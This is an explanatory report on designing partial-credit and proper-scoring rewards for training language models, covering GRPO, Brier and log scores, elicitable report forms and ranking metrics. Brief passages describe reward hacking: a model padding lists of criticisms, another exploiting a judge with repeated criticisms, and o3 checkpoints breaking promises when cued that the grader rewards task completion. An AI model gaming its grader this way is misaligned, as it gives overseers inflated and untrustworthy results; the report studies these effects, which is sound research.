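# Partial credit that rewards honest uncertainty: scoring rankings, lists and structured answers in model training

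## What it means for a reward to favour honest answers

Partial credit, in the training of language models, is any reward between those for a wholly wrong output and a wholly right one. Developers use it when a task has no single short answer to mark, such as a ranked list of diagnoses, a form with a dozen fields, or a program that passes some of its tests. A grader, which can be a short program, a test suite or another language model, gives each output a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. When the right answer is uncertain, the scoring formula determines whether the output that scores best on average is one that states the uncertainty accurately or one that is a padded list, a vague answer or a confident guess. The mathematics for distinguishing these cases predates language models and began in weather forecasting, where statisticians wanted to score forecasters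 so that they could not gain by reporting probabilities that differed from their actual beliefs.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using rewards for its outputs, without giving it example answers to copy. The variant that now dominates for mathematics and code is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes a typical set-up. The model writes 16 answers to each question and puts each final result in a fixed place, such as a box. A rule-based checker compares the result with the known solution; for programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases check the answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's own reward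 and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less probable. Nobody marks the reasoning that leads to the result. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The subtraction is also the weak spot. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every difference is zero, and the question teaches the model nothing. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones, where p is the chance that any one answer is right:

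1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each answer has a small chance p of success, a group of G answers has a chance of roughly G times p of giving any signal. With 16 answers per group, about 15% of groups give a signal when p is 1%, and about 1.6% do when p is 0.1%. Hard questions, where the model has most to learn, are therefore the most likely to give no signal.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 200 short Python problems, in groups of four answers. They found that 83% of the answers earned zero, and 74% of the groups gave no learning signal because all four answers earned the same reward. If the failures had been spread evenly across the problems and the run, only about 47% of groups would have had identical rewards, so the failures must have clustered, presumably on the harder problems and in the early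 steps.

Partial credit is the obvious remedy, since a half-right answer then scores above a wholly wrong one and the group no longer ties. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Tencent model that carries out long jobs in a Linux terminal. Complete successes were too rare to learn from, so they gave one twentieth of a point for every check the finished work passed. The share of benchmark tasks the model solved rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Their earlier all-or-nothing run had peaked at 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so the gap between the two runs is weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

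*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison on a much smaller scale. A model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool, and only the reward changed between conditions. One condition rewarded only exact matches, and the other two rewarded overlap with the correct answer. The exact-match reward produced the worst results with all three random seeds, even when the final test counted exact matches. The result comes from one model and one training corpus, and the paper proposes a mechanism but does not establish it.

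Partial credit can either speed up learning or stall it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers outputs that must satisfy two constraints, with half a point for each. If the model starts out much more likely to produce half-right outputs than fully right ones, training can stall on the half-right ones. The paper also found cases where the model learned both constraints quickly under partial credit but failed under the all-or-nothing reward.

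### Belief, report and expected reward

So far, this report has discussed how fast a model learns. A separate question is what the model learns to output when it lacks the information to determine the answer. Stating that question requires three terms.

The model's *belief* is the set of probabilities that its information gives to the possible correct answers. A model can be uncertain even about a question of fact, where the answer is already fixed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or limited computing can still be uncertain which. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, similarly treat belief as a probability distribution over the possible answer keys. This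 is an idealisation, since a real model need not contain an explicit table of these probabilities.

The *report* is whatever the model outputs and the grader scores: an answer, a list, an ordering, a set of fields or probabilities. The *expected reward* of a report is its average reward, taken over the belief. For each possible correct answer, take the reward that the report would earn if that answer were the right one, multiply by the answer's probability, and add up:

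expected reward of report q = Σ pᵢ × R(q, i)

Here pᵢ is the probability that answer i is correct, and R(q, i) is the reward for report q when it is. Expected reward matters because training covers many thousands of questions. Across questions on which the model has about equally good information, its average reward is close to the expected reward, and the algorithm strengthens the ways of answering that lead to more reward.

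Saying that a reward gives an incentive to guess means only that the training objective is higher when the model guesses. It implies no motive in the model. A model can learn to pad its lists simply because padded lists scored well. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent need not value the reward or have any idea of it.

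There is some evidence that some models can come to aim at the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, some implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and others that it rewards honesty. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after the task-completion documents and 9% after the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. These results bear on how a model might use its knowledge of which report earns the most reward once training is over, but they don't change which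 report that is.

### Proper and strictly proper rewards

A reward is *proper* if, whatever the model believes, no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. Economists would call a proper reward incentive-compatible, and the two terms are interchangeable here. A grader that gives every output the same reward is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless for encouraging honesty because dishonest reports earn as much as honest ones.

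Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 sought a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy first stated the general definition clearly in 1956. Like most recent literature, Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so lower is better. Reversing the sign turns a penalty into a reward.

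Brier's own score covers the simplest case, one event that either happens or does not. The report is a probability q. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the Brier score is the squared gap between q and the outcome. Suppose the belief is p. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

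p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from being uncertain, and no choice of q can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one and the score is strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for claiming certainty (q = 1).

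The penalty favours honest reports because the gap between q and the outcome is squared. Without the squaring, its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line slopes downward, so the best report is always 1. At a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. The penalty is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), has the slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative for q below p and positive for q above it, so the only minimum is again at q = p. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for something that then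 happens approaches zero.

### What a 0/1 reward leaves out

In ordinary checkable-reward training, the model isn't asked for a probability, and it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Take a question about the year of some event, and suppose that, given the model's information, the probability is 0.5 for 1912, 0.3 for 1913 and 0.2 for 1914. The expected reward for naming a year equals its probability, and the expected reward for "I don't know" is 0, so "1912" is the answer with the highest expected reward.

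Now suppose there is much less information and the belief is 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The best report is still "1912". A user who sees that answer cannot tell whether it is a fairly good bet or close to a three-way toss-up, and the reward does not encourage the model to distinguish the two. Kalai and colleagues prove the general result that abstaining is never optimal, whatever the belief, under any grader that gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong answers and abstentions. The 0/1 reward is sound for eliciting the most probable answer. What else a reward can elicit about a belief depends on the kind of report it scores, and recovering the 0.5 requires a more detailed report, such as one that attaches a probability to each answer.

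Asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers would recover its uncertainty only if it named each year with a frequency that matched its belief. Answering that way scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average, against 0.5 for saying "1912" every time, so training also pushes the frequencies towards all or nothing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise concludes that overconfidence is the expected result, because a 0/1 reward favours accuracy and is not a proper score for the model's probabilities.

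Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a 0/1 reward and then had it state its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The same model had done only slightly better than chance before training, so it lost little of this ability in training.

### Faults in the scheme and faults in the grader

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the designer did not intend and that does not serve the task. The term covers two problems that need different fixes. A *scheme fault* is gaming that earns reward even when the grader works perfectly, because the reward is not proper. A *grader fault* is gaming that earns reward because the grader gives credit by mistake.

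*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to criticise pairs of answers, with a reward that compared its criticisms with those of human annotators. The reward at first used recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model's list also contained. The model began producing large numbers of criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Even a flawless judge would have rewarded this padding, because under recall an extra criticism with a 2% chance of matching can raise the score and can never lower it.

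They then switched to F1, which also penalises surplus items. Late in a long training run, the model began to repeat the same criticisms, and the reward rose unreasonably. This happened because the language model doing the comparison gave credit for repetitions it should have discounted, not because of a flaw in the formula.

Because of grader faults, DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models, which are networks that predict a quality score, out of its reasoning training and relied on fixed rules. Such rules are harder to exploit, but they don't fix a scheme fault, since a checker that never makes an error still gives full credit for a lucky guess at 0.36. Wang and colleagues needed a different fix for each problem. They changed the formula to address the padding, and told the judging model to check first for repeated arguments to address the repetitions.

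## Choosing what the answer should reveal

The form of a report limits what a reward can elicit, so the designer has to choose the form before writing a formula for partial credit. Richer forms reveal more of the model's belief but take longer to write and read. For some forms that look sensible, no reward makes honest reporting the best strategy.

### Forms of report

Suppose again that the belief is 0.5 for 1912, 0.3 for 1913 and 0.2 for 1914. The table gives the honest report in each form, with a cutoff of 25% where the form needs one.

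| Form | Honest report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1912 | How probable 1912 is, and everything about the other years |
| Set | 1912 and 1913, in no order | Which of the two is more probable |
| Ordering | 1912, 1913, 1914 | The gaps between the probabilities |
| Ordering with a cutoff | 1912, 1913, stop | The exact probabilities |
| Probabilities for some answers | 1912: 0.5 | How the other half divides |
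| Full distribution | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Nothing |

The flatter belief of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 gives the same ranking, so neither a single answer nor a ranked list alone shows the difference. A cutoff of 25% does show it, because only the flatter belief puts all three years on the list.

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) proposes that crowdsourcing workers who label data should select every option they believe could possibly be correct, which captures partial knowledge that a single choice would lose. This standard is hard to reward exactly. Suppose that listing all three years is the best report whenever each has some probability, however small. Expected reward changes smoothly with the belief, so the full list must still be at least tied for best when the probability of 1914 reaches zero. A model that gives 1914 zero probability can therefore include it without lowering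 its expected reward. To penalize this padding, the designer needs a probability cutoff above zero for including an answer.

Versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores for several answers elicit the full distribution. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) points out that a designer who has the distribution can compute any other feature of the belief from it. Asking for the full distribution is practical for a multiple-choice question, but a free-text question can have thousands of possible answers, so the designer usually has to settle for a much smaller set of possible reports.

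### Which menus allow an honest reward

Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied questions where the responder picks exactly one answer from a finite list and the reward depends on that answer and the outcome. The list could contain labels, or all the orderings of five candidates. For each answer, the designer specifies the beliefs that make it the honest choice. A suitable reward must make that answer the best choice under those beliefs and no others.

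With three possible answers, the possible beliefs form a triangle. Each corner is certainty in one answer, and the centre is an even three-way split. The designer's specification divides this triangle into regions, one for each item.

A reward can produce a given division of beliefs into regions, each with its own best report, only if every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This is because the expected reward of a fixed report r, Σ pᵢ × R(r, i), is linear in the belief. Suppose r is a best report at two beliefs, p and p′, and let m = αp + (1 − α)p′, with α between 0 and 1. The expected reward of r at m is then α times its value at p plus (1 − α) times its value at p′. Any other report s has an expected reward at m that mixes its own two values in the same proportions, and neither exceeds r's value at the same belief. So r is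 also a best report at m.

The regions must also fit together as a power diagram. To draw one, give each report r a point s_r, its site, and a number w_r, its weight. A belief p belongs to the report for which the squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest:

‖p − s_r‖² − w_r

With equal weights, each belief simply goes to its nearest site. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give a short proof that generalises Lambert and Shoham's result. Write the rewards for report r as a list of numbers, one per possible answer, and let the site be half of that list and the weight be ‖s_r‖². Expanding the square gives

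‖p − s_r‖² − w_r = ‖p‖² − Σ pᵢ × R(r, i)

The term ‖p‖² is the same for every report, so the report with the smallest adjusted distance has the highest expected reward. Any reward therefore produces a power diagram. Conversely, a designer who has the sites and weights can use the reward R(r, i) = 2s_{r,i} + w_r − ‖s_r‖², where s_{r,i} is the i-th coordinate of the site. Sites at the corners of the triangle with equal weights give the 0/1 reward for naming the most probable answer, up to scale and an added constant.

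A report can have convex regions and still be impossible to elicit. One example is the instruction "name 1912 if it is more likely than not; otherwise name the likelier of 1913 and 1914". All three regions are convex. But for the model to switch between 1912 and each other year exactly where 1912 has probability one half, the difference between the expected rewards for 1912 and that year must be a multiple of p₁₉₁₂ − ½. Subtracting one of these differences from the other shows that the comparison between 1913 and 1914 also depends only on the probability of 1912, when it should depend on which of those two is likelier. No reward can elicit this report. A workable version has the model always answer two questions: whether 1912 is more likely than not, and which of 1913 and 1914 is likelier. Adding together a reward for each question elicits both answers.

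For larger menus, *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) provides a linear program that takes the proposed regions, described by linear inequalities, and either finds sites and weights or shows that none exist.

### Orderings pass and "I am unsure" fails

Ranking the answers by probability passes the test. When the possible answers are three years, the lines where two probabilities are equal run from each corner of the triangle to the middle of the opposite side, cutting the triangle into six regions, one per ordering. The sites can be the six ways of assigning the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to the years, with equal weights. All six sites are equally far from the origin, so the nearest site to a belief is the one with the largest sum Σ sᵢpᵢ. If an assignment gives the smaller of two numbers to the more likely of two years, swapping them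 raises the sum. The nearest site therefore gives 3 to the most likely year and 1 to the least likely. The same argument works for any number of answers, including ten, which have 3,628,800 orderings, and it leads to rewards based on position in a list.

Asking only for a label of overall uncertainty fails, although it looks far simpler. Suppose the labels are "close to uniform", "intermediate" and "far from uniform". A model that is certain of 1912 should choose "far", and so should a model that is certain of 1913 or of 1914. To encourage this, "far" must get a higher reward than "close" whichever of those years is the true answer. But then "far" also gets a higher reward when the model's belief is exactly uniform. A reward computed from only the label and the true answer therefore cannot favor "far" for models that are certain and also favor "close" for a model that has no idea of the year.

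A reward can elicit the label after all if it uses a second observation, as Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) found in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*. Two independent draws from a distribution match with probability Σ pᵢ². For three answers, this is 1/3 at the uniform belief and 1 at certainty, and subtracting 1/3 gives the squared distance from uniform. Suppose "close" always scores 0, while "far" scores 0.65 if the draws match and −0.35 if they don't. The expected reward for "far" is then the chance of a match minus 0.35. That is positive for the belief 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the chance is 0.38, and negative for the flatter belief, where it is about 0.33.

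The method needs outcomes that vary, such as repeated runs of an experiment. It doesn't work for the year of an event, because looking it up twice gives the same year. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that with one observation, recovering Σ pᵢ² takes as many numbers as reporting the whole distribution.

Numerical ranges have a related problem. Frongillo and Kash prove that no reward elicits the shortest range that contains the true value with 90% probability. The length of that range can jump when the belief changes slightly, but expected reward cannot. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the belief is a safer request, because there are rewards that elicit percentiles.

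### Labels about a stated answer

"Far from uniform" fails because it doesn't distinguish certainty about 1912 from certainty about 1914. Attaching a confidence label to a named answer does. For example, the report could be a year plus "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" year earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while a "sure" year earns 2 if right and loses 3 if wrong. For a year with probability p, the expected reward is p with "unsure" and 5p − 3 with "sure", and the two are equal at p = 0.75. Both rise with p, so the best report always names the most probable year, and it includes "sure" only when that year's probability is above 75%.

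However, the rewards for the answer and the label have to be designed together. Pęski and Stewart (2025) warn in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* that a badly designed bonus for confidence can reward an obviously wrong answer more than the model's best guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the model also earns 3 × (1 − Brier penalty) for its stated confidence. If its best guess is 1912, with a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75 on average, while giving the obviously wrong answer 1066 with a confidence of zero earns 3.

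Their remedy is a condition they call alignment. Roughly, the quantity in the question must match the reward for the answer, apart from a term that depends only on the truth and a rescaling that may depend on the answer. The chance that a multiple-choice answer is right meets the condition because it equals the expected 0/1 reward. On a test with several questions, the expected number of right answers also meets it. The chance of scoring above a fixed cutoff does not, and any reward for reporting that chance makes it worthwhile, under some beliefs, to change an answer. Keeping the reward small limits the problem to near-ties between answers but doesn't remove it.

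A designer who can ask more questions can avoid this problem. In *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) have the responder state the quantity for every available answer, including those not chosen, and score all of the statements by squared error. This part of the score is the same whichever answer the responder chose, so it cannot distort the choice. With three candidate years, the responder would give a probability for each year. The number of questions grows with the number of possible answers, although Chen and colleagues show that fewer are enough when some of the quantities are combinations of others.

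### Changing a reward without spoiling it

Designers usually adjust a reward before using it in training, and some adjustments keep a proper reward proper. It stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant or added to another proper reward for the same report. It also stays proper when the designer adds a term that depends only on the true answer, such as extra points on questions with obscure answers, because the term changes the expected reward of every report by the same amount. The added term may also depend on what other models reported.

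Frongillo and Kash show that when no more regions meet at any point than the geometry requires (three, in a triangle), all rewards that elicit the menu are rescaled and shifted copies of one another. Naming the most probable of three years meets this condition, so the 0/1 reward is essentially the only choice. The regions for the six orderings all meet at the centre, which leaves more freedom, so 10, 2 and 1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1.

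Other changes can break a proper reward:

- Multiplying by a factor that depends on the true answer. If naming 1914 correctly earns triple because late dates are rare in the data, its expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and overtakes the 0.5 for 1912.
- Applying a threshold or a curve. Suppose a forecast earns full credit when its Brier penalty is below 0.05 and nothing otherwise. At a belief of 0.7, the honest forecast has a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49 and never earns anything, while a forecast of 0.9 earns full credit 70% of the time. Capping a logarithmic score is a milder change of the same sort.
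- Adding a term that depends on the report. A bonus of 0.25 for confident wording would lower the threshold for "sure" in the example above from 75% to about 69%.
- Dividing by something that varies with the outcome, such as the total score of all competitors. The division by a group's standard deviation in GRPO also carries this risk.

### Paying only the best of several reports

A contest that rewards only the highest scorer can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even if the scoring rule is proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both are honest, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting a probability above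 0.9, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. Exaggerating helps because the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle in an interview afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

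Training that keeps only the best-scoring of several sampled forecasts has the same flaw. If the model's belief that an event will happen is 0.8 and the samples scatter around that value, the highest forecast is kept whenever the event happens, which is four times in five, so the forecasts drift upwards.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can be strictly proper. Their alternative is a lottery. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

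1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average score of the others)

where Rᵢ is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, with higher scores better. The forecaster's own report affects only Rᵢ. The rest of the formula is a positive scaling and a term that the forecaster cannot influence, so honesty maximises the chance of winning. In the example, with 1 minus the Brier penalty as the score and an honest rival at 0.9, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 49.4% by reporting 0.95.

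As those figures suggest, the lottery only weakly favours accuracy. For a single event, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. If there are many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they also treat the events as independent. Training does not require a single prize, so it is simpler to reward every sampled report by its own score.

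## Rewarding the order of a ranked list

A reward based on the correct answer's position in a list can get a model to order the candidates by probability. If exactly one answer is correct, almost any such reward works. If several answers can be correct at once, the standard ways of scoring a ranked list favour different orders for the same beliefs, and some favour putting a less probable answer first.

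### One correct answer

Suppose the model must list a fixed number of different answers. The grader gives w₁ points if the correct answer stands first, w₂ if it stands second and so on, and nothing if it is missing. This is a *position reward*. If p(r) is the probability of the answer in place r, the expected reward is

Σ wᵣ × p(r)

The swapping argument that worked for the numbers 3, 2 and 1 covers any weights that fall from each place to the next. If answer a stands directly above answer b, in places r and r + 1, although b is more probable, swapping them raises the expected reward by

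(wᵣ − wᵣ₊₁) × (p_b − p_a)

Both factors are positive, so the best order runs from most to least probable. Replacing a listed answer with a more probable one that was left out also raises the expected reward, as long as the last place pays something. So every position reward with positive, strictly decreasing weights is strictly proper for an ordering. (If two answers are equally probable, either order is honest.)

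The best-known example is the *reciprocal rank*, which gives a score of 1/r when the correct answer is in position r. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to 1912, 0.3 to 1913 and 0.2 to 1914, the honest order lists the years from most to least likely and has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.717. Swapping the first two years lowers the expected score to 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.617.

Mistakes lower in the list lose much less credit. Swapping 1913 and 1914 loses only 0.017, and the weights for places 9 and 10 of a longer list differ by 1/90. Noise in sampled rewards can easily hide differences that small. Weights that fall in equal steps, such as 10, 9, 8, give each neighbouring pair the same incentive.

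The list cannot show how large the probabilities are, whatever weights are chosen. Their sizes do affect the average reward, which is only 0.628 for the flatter belief of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, but a user cannot see that from one list.

Some graders give full credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in the top k, so the weights are 1 for the first k places and 0 after that. Swapping two answers within the top k doesn't change the reward, so the model has an incentive to list the k most probable answers but not to order them. With k = 2, "1913, 1912" earns the same 0.8 as "1912, 1913", and a user who takes the first item as the model's best guess may be misled. Adding even a small multiple of the reciprocal rank to the reward fixes this, because each place then has a lower weight than the one before it.

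### Several correct answers

Search queries usually have more than one right answer, and four search-engine metrics are now used as training rewards or to evaluate trained models.

- *Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) adds up 1/log₂(1 + r) over the places r that hold correct items. The first three places pay 1, 0.631 and 0.5.
- *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) divides DCG by the highest DCG that any order could have earned on that question, so a perfect order always scores 1.
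- *Average precision* looks at each correct item in turn, takes the share of items from the top down to that place that are correct, and averages these shares.
- *Expected reciprocal rank* imagines a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying item, which earns 1/r. If the item in place r satisfies the user with probability Rᵣ, the score is Σ (1/r) × Rᵣ × (1 − R₁) × … × (1 − Rᵣ₋₁). The usual formula sets R to one half for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one when there are only two grades. Setting it to 1 for a correct item gives the plain reciprocal rank.

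For example, a search for "jaguar" might return three results. A and B are about the animal, and C is about the car. The model assigns probability 0.6 to the user meaning the animal, which would make A and B both right, and 0.4 to the user meaning the car, which would make only C right. A and B are interchangeable, so there are three orders to compare. The table gives the expected reward of each, with the best in bold.

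| Order | DCG | NDCG | Reciprocal rank | Expected reciprocal rank | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | **1.179** | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.442 | 0.733 |
| A, C, B | 1.152 | 0.804 | **0.800** | **0.450** | 0.700 |
| C, A, B | 1.079 | **0.816** | 0.700 | 0.400 | **0.750** |

DCG gives each correct item the weight of its position, regardless of which other items are correct. Its expected value is therefore the sum of each item's probability of being correct times the weight of its position, and the swap proof still applies. A and B each have probability 0.6 and C has 0.4, so the best order is A, B, C, with an expected DCG of 0.6 × (1 + 0.631) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.179.

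Reciprocal rank counts only the first correct item. Whenever B is right, A is also right and already gets the full reward in first place, so putting B second adds nothing. C is right under the other meaning, so putting it second helps. The order A, C, B has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.733 for A, B, C.

The order with the highest expected NDCG puts C first, although C is more likely wrong than right. If the user means the animal, the best possible DCG is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so A and B each earn only 1/1.631 = 0.613 of their place's weight. If the user means the car, the best possible DCG is 1 and C earns the full weight. On average, A and B are each worth 0.6 × 0.613 = 0.368 per unit of weight, and C is worth 0.4. The order C, A, B therefore earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.368 × (0.631 + 0.5) = 0.816. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*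 (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) gives the general rule, which is to sort items by the expected value of their gain divided by the normaliser.

The normaliser depends on the true answer, and multiplying a proper reward by such a factor can make it improper. Designers use it so that questions with many right answers don't dominate the average. If every question has the same number of right answers, all equally good, the normaliser is a constant and doesn't change the best order. Otherwise, designers can divide DCG by a fixed number, such as the DCG of a list with every place correct, which also keeps scores between 0 and 1 and leaves the best order unchanged.

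Normalising has another drawback when feedback is scarce. In *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback*, Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016) study a learner that ranks the same items for a long series of users and is told only how relevant the top item was to each user. Under DCG, the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed order can shrink to zero. They prove that no method can guarantee this under NDCG or average precision.

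Average precision favours keeping A and B together. The second correct item earns more when no wrong item separates it from the first, so the order with C in the middle scores lowest of the three. C, A, B earns 0.6 × (1/2 + 2/3)/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) uses the "jaguar" query to contrast expected reciprocal rank, which leads to lists that alternate between meanings, with average precision, which leads to lists that group them.

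When relevance is graded, the usual DCG gives an item of grade y a gain of 2^y − 1 in place of 1, and the best order sorts items by expected gain. An item with a 20% chance of grade 3 and no value otherwise has an expected gain of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so it should rank above an item certain to have grade 1, whose gain is 1. A designer who doesn't want such unlikely items at the top can use gains that rise more slowly with grade.

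### Where ranking by probability stops being best

DCG favours the order given by information retrieval's *probability ranking principle*, which holds that a system should list documents from most to least likely to be relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle follows from certain assumptions and fails without them. In his account, the main difficulty is that the principle treats each document independently of the rest.

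Sorting by probability fails in the "jaguar" example under reciprocal rank because A and B are right or wrong together. Duchi and colleagues prove that sorting by probability also maximizes expected reciprocal rank when the items' chances of satisfying the user are independent.

Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, studied the case where a user needs only one relevant document. Finding the ten documents most likely to include at least one relevant document is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Their simple approximation first picks the document most likely to be relevant, then picks each later one as if all those above it were irrelevant. In the example, it picks A, then C, which is certain to be right if A is wrong.

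For the query "Trojan horse", this rule's top ten documents covered five meanings, while sorting by probability covered three. On 249 queries from TREC, a series of public retrieval contests, switching from probability sorting to this rule raised the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten from 79.1% to 83.5%, a statistically significant gain. The share of top-ten documents that were relevant fell from 33.3% to 26.9%. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.563 to 0.579, but that difference could have been due to chance.

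An order like A, C, B is the best one for showing a user something useful as soon as possible, and it isn't dishonest in itself, since a user who knows its purpose can read it correctly. It misleads when the interface presents the list as running from most to least likely, because under reciprocal rank an answer's place depends on which answers are above it. DCG is the better choice for a designer who wants the order to reflect each answer's own probability.

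### Training a model that scores each item

Most search systems give each item a numerical score and sort by it. Small changes in the scores usually leave the order unchanged, so the metric stays flat and then jumps when two scores cross. Gradient-based training needs a slope to follow, so developers train on a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. They prefer convex surrogates, which are roughly bowl-shaped, because training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest overall. A surrogate is *consistent* with a metric if minimizing the surrogate, with enough data and a flexible enough model, also brings the metric to its best possible value.

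Calauzènes and Usunier show that such a surrogate exists for sorted scores exactly when each item has a value, computed from the true labels, such that sorting by its expectation is always optimal. Regression on that value with squared error is then enough. For DCG the value is the item's gain, and for NDCG it is the gain divided by the normaliser. In the "jaguar" example, a model trained by regression for NDCG would score A and B at 0.368 and C at 0.4. Precision in the top k also has such a value. For metrics without one, no convex surrogate is consistent.

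Average precision and expected reciprocal rank fall into the second group. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) proved this in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, using a belief like the one above. Under expected reciprocal rank, the orders A, C, B and B, C, A tie for best, and they show that a consistent surrogate must give nearly its lowest value to scores for either order. On the straight line between these two sets of scores, there is a point where A and B have equal scores, and because the surrogate is convex, its value there is also close to the minimum. At that point C is above both, below both or tied with them, so sorting can put C first or last, and neither position gives a best order.

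*Pairwise disagreement* belongs to the same group. It counts the stated preferences of the form "i is better than j" that an order contradicts. Duchi and colleagues prove that even finding the order with the fewest expected contradictions is NP-hard. They also show that many common convex losses built from differences between scores are inconsistent even when there is little noise, preferences reinforce one another and the best order is easy to find.

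Average precision and pairwise disagreement need more than one score per item. In *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) count how many numbers a model must learn for a convex surrogate to be consistent, even if the model can turn those numbers into an order by some method other than sorting. For NDCG with n items, n numbers are enough. Average precision needs at least n(n − 1)/2 − 4 and pairwise disagreement at least n(n − 1)/2 − 2, which for ten items is 41 and 43. Average precision needs so many because its formula contains a term for every pair of items that are both correct. Its expected value therefore depends on how likely each pair is to be correct together, which can't be worked out from each item's separate probability.

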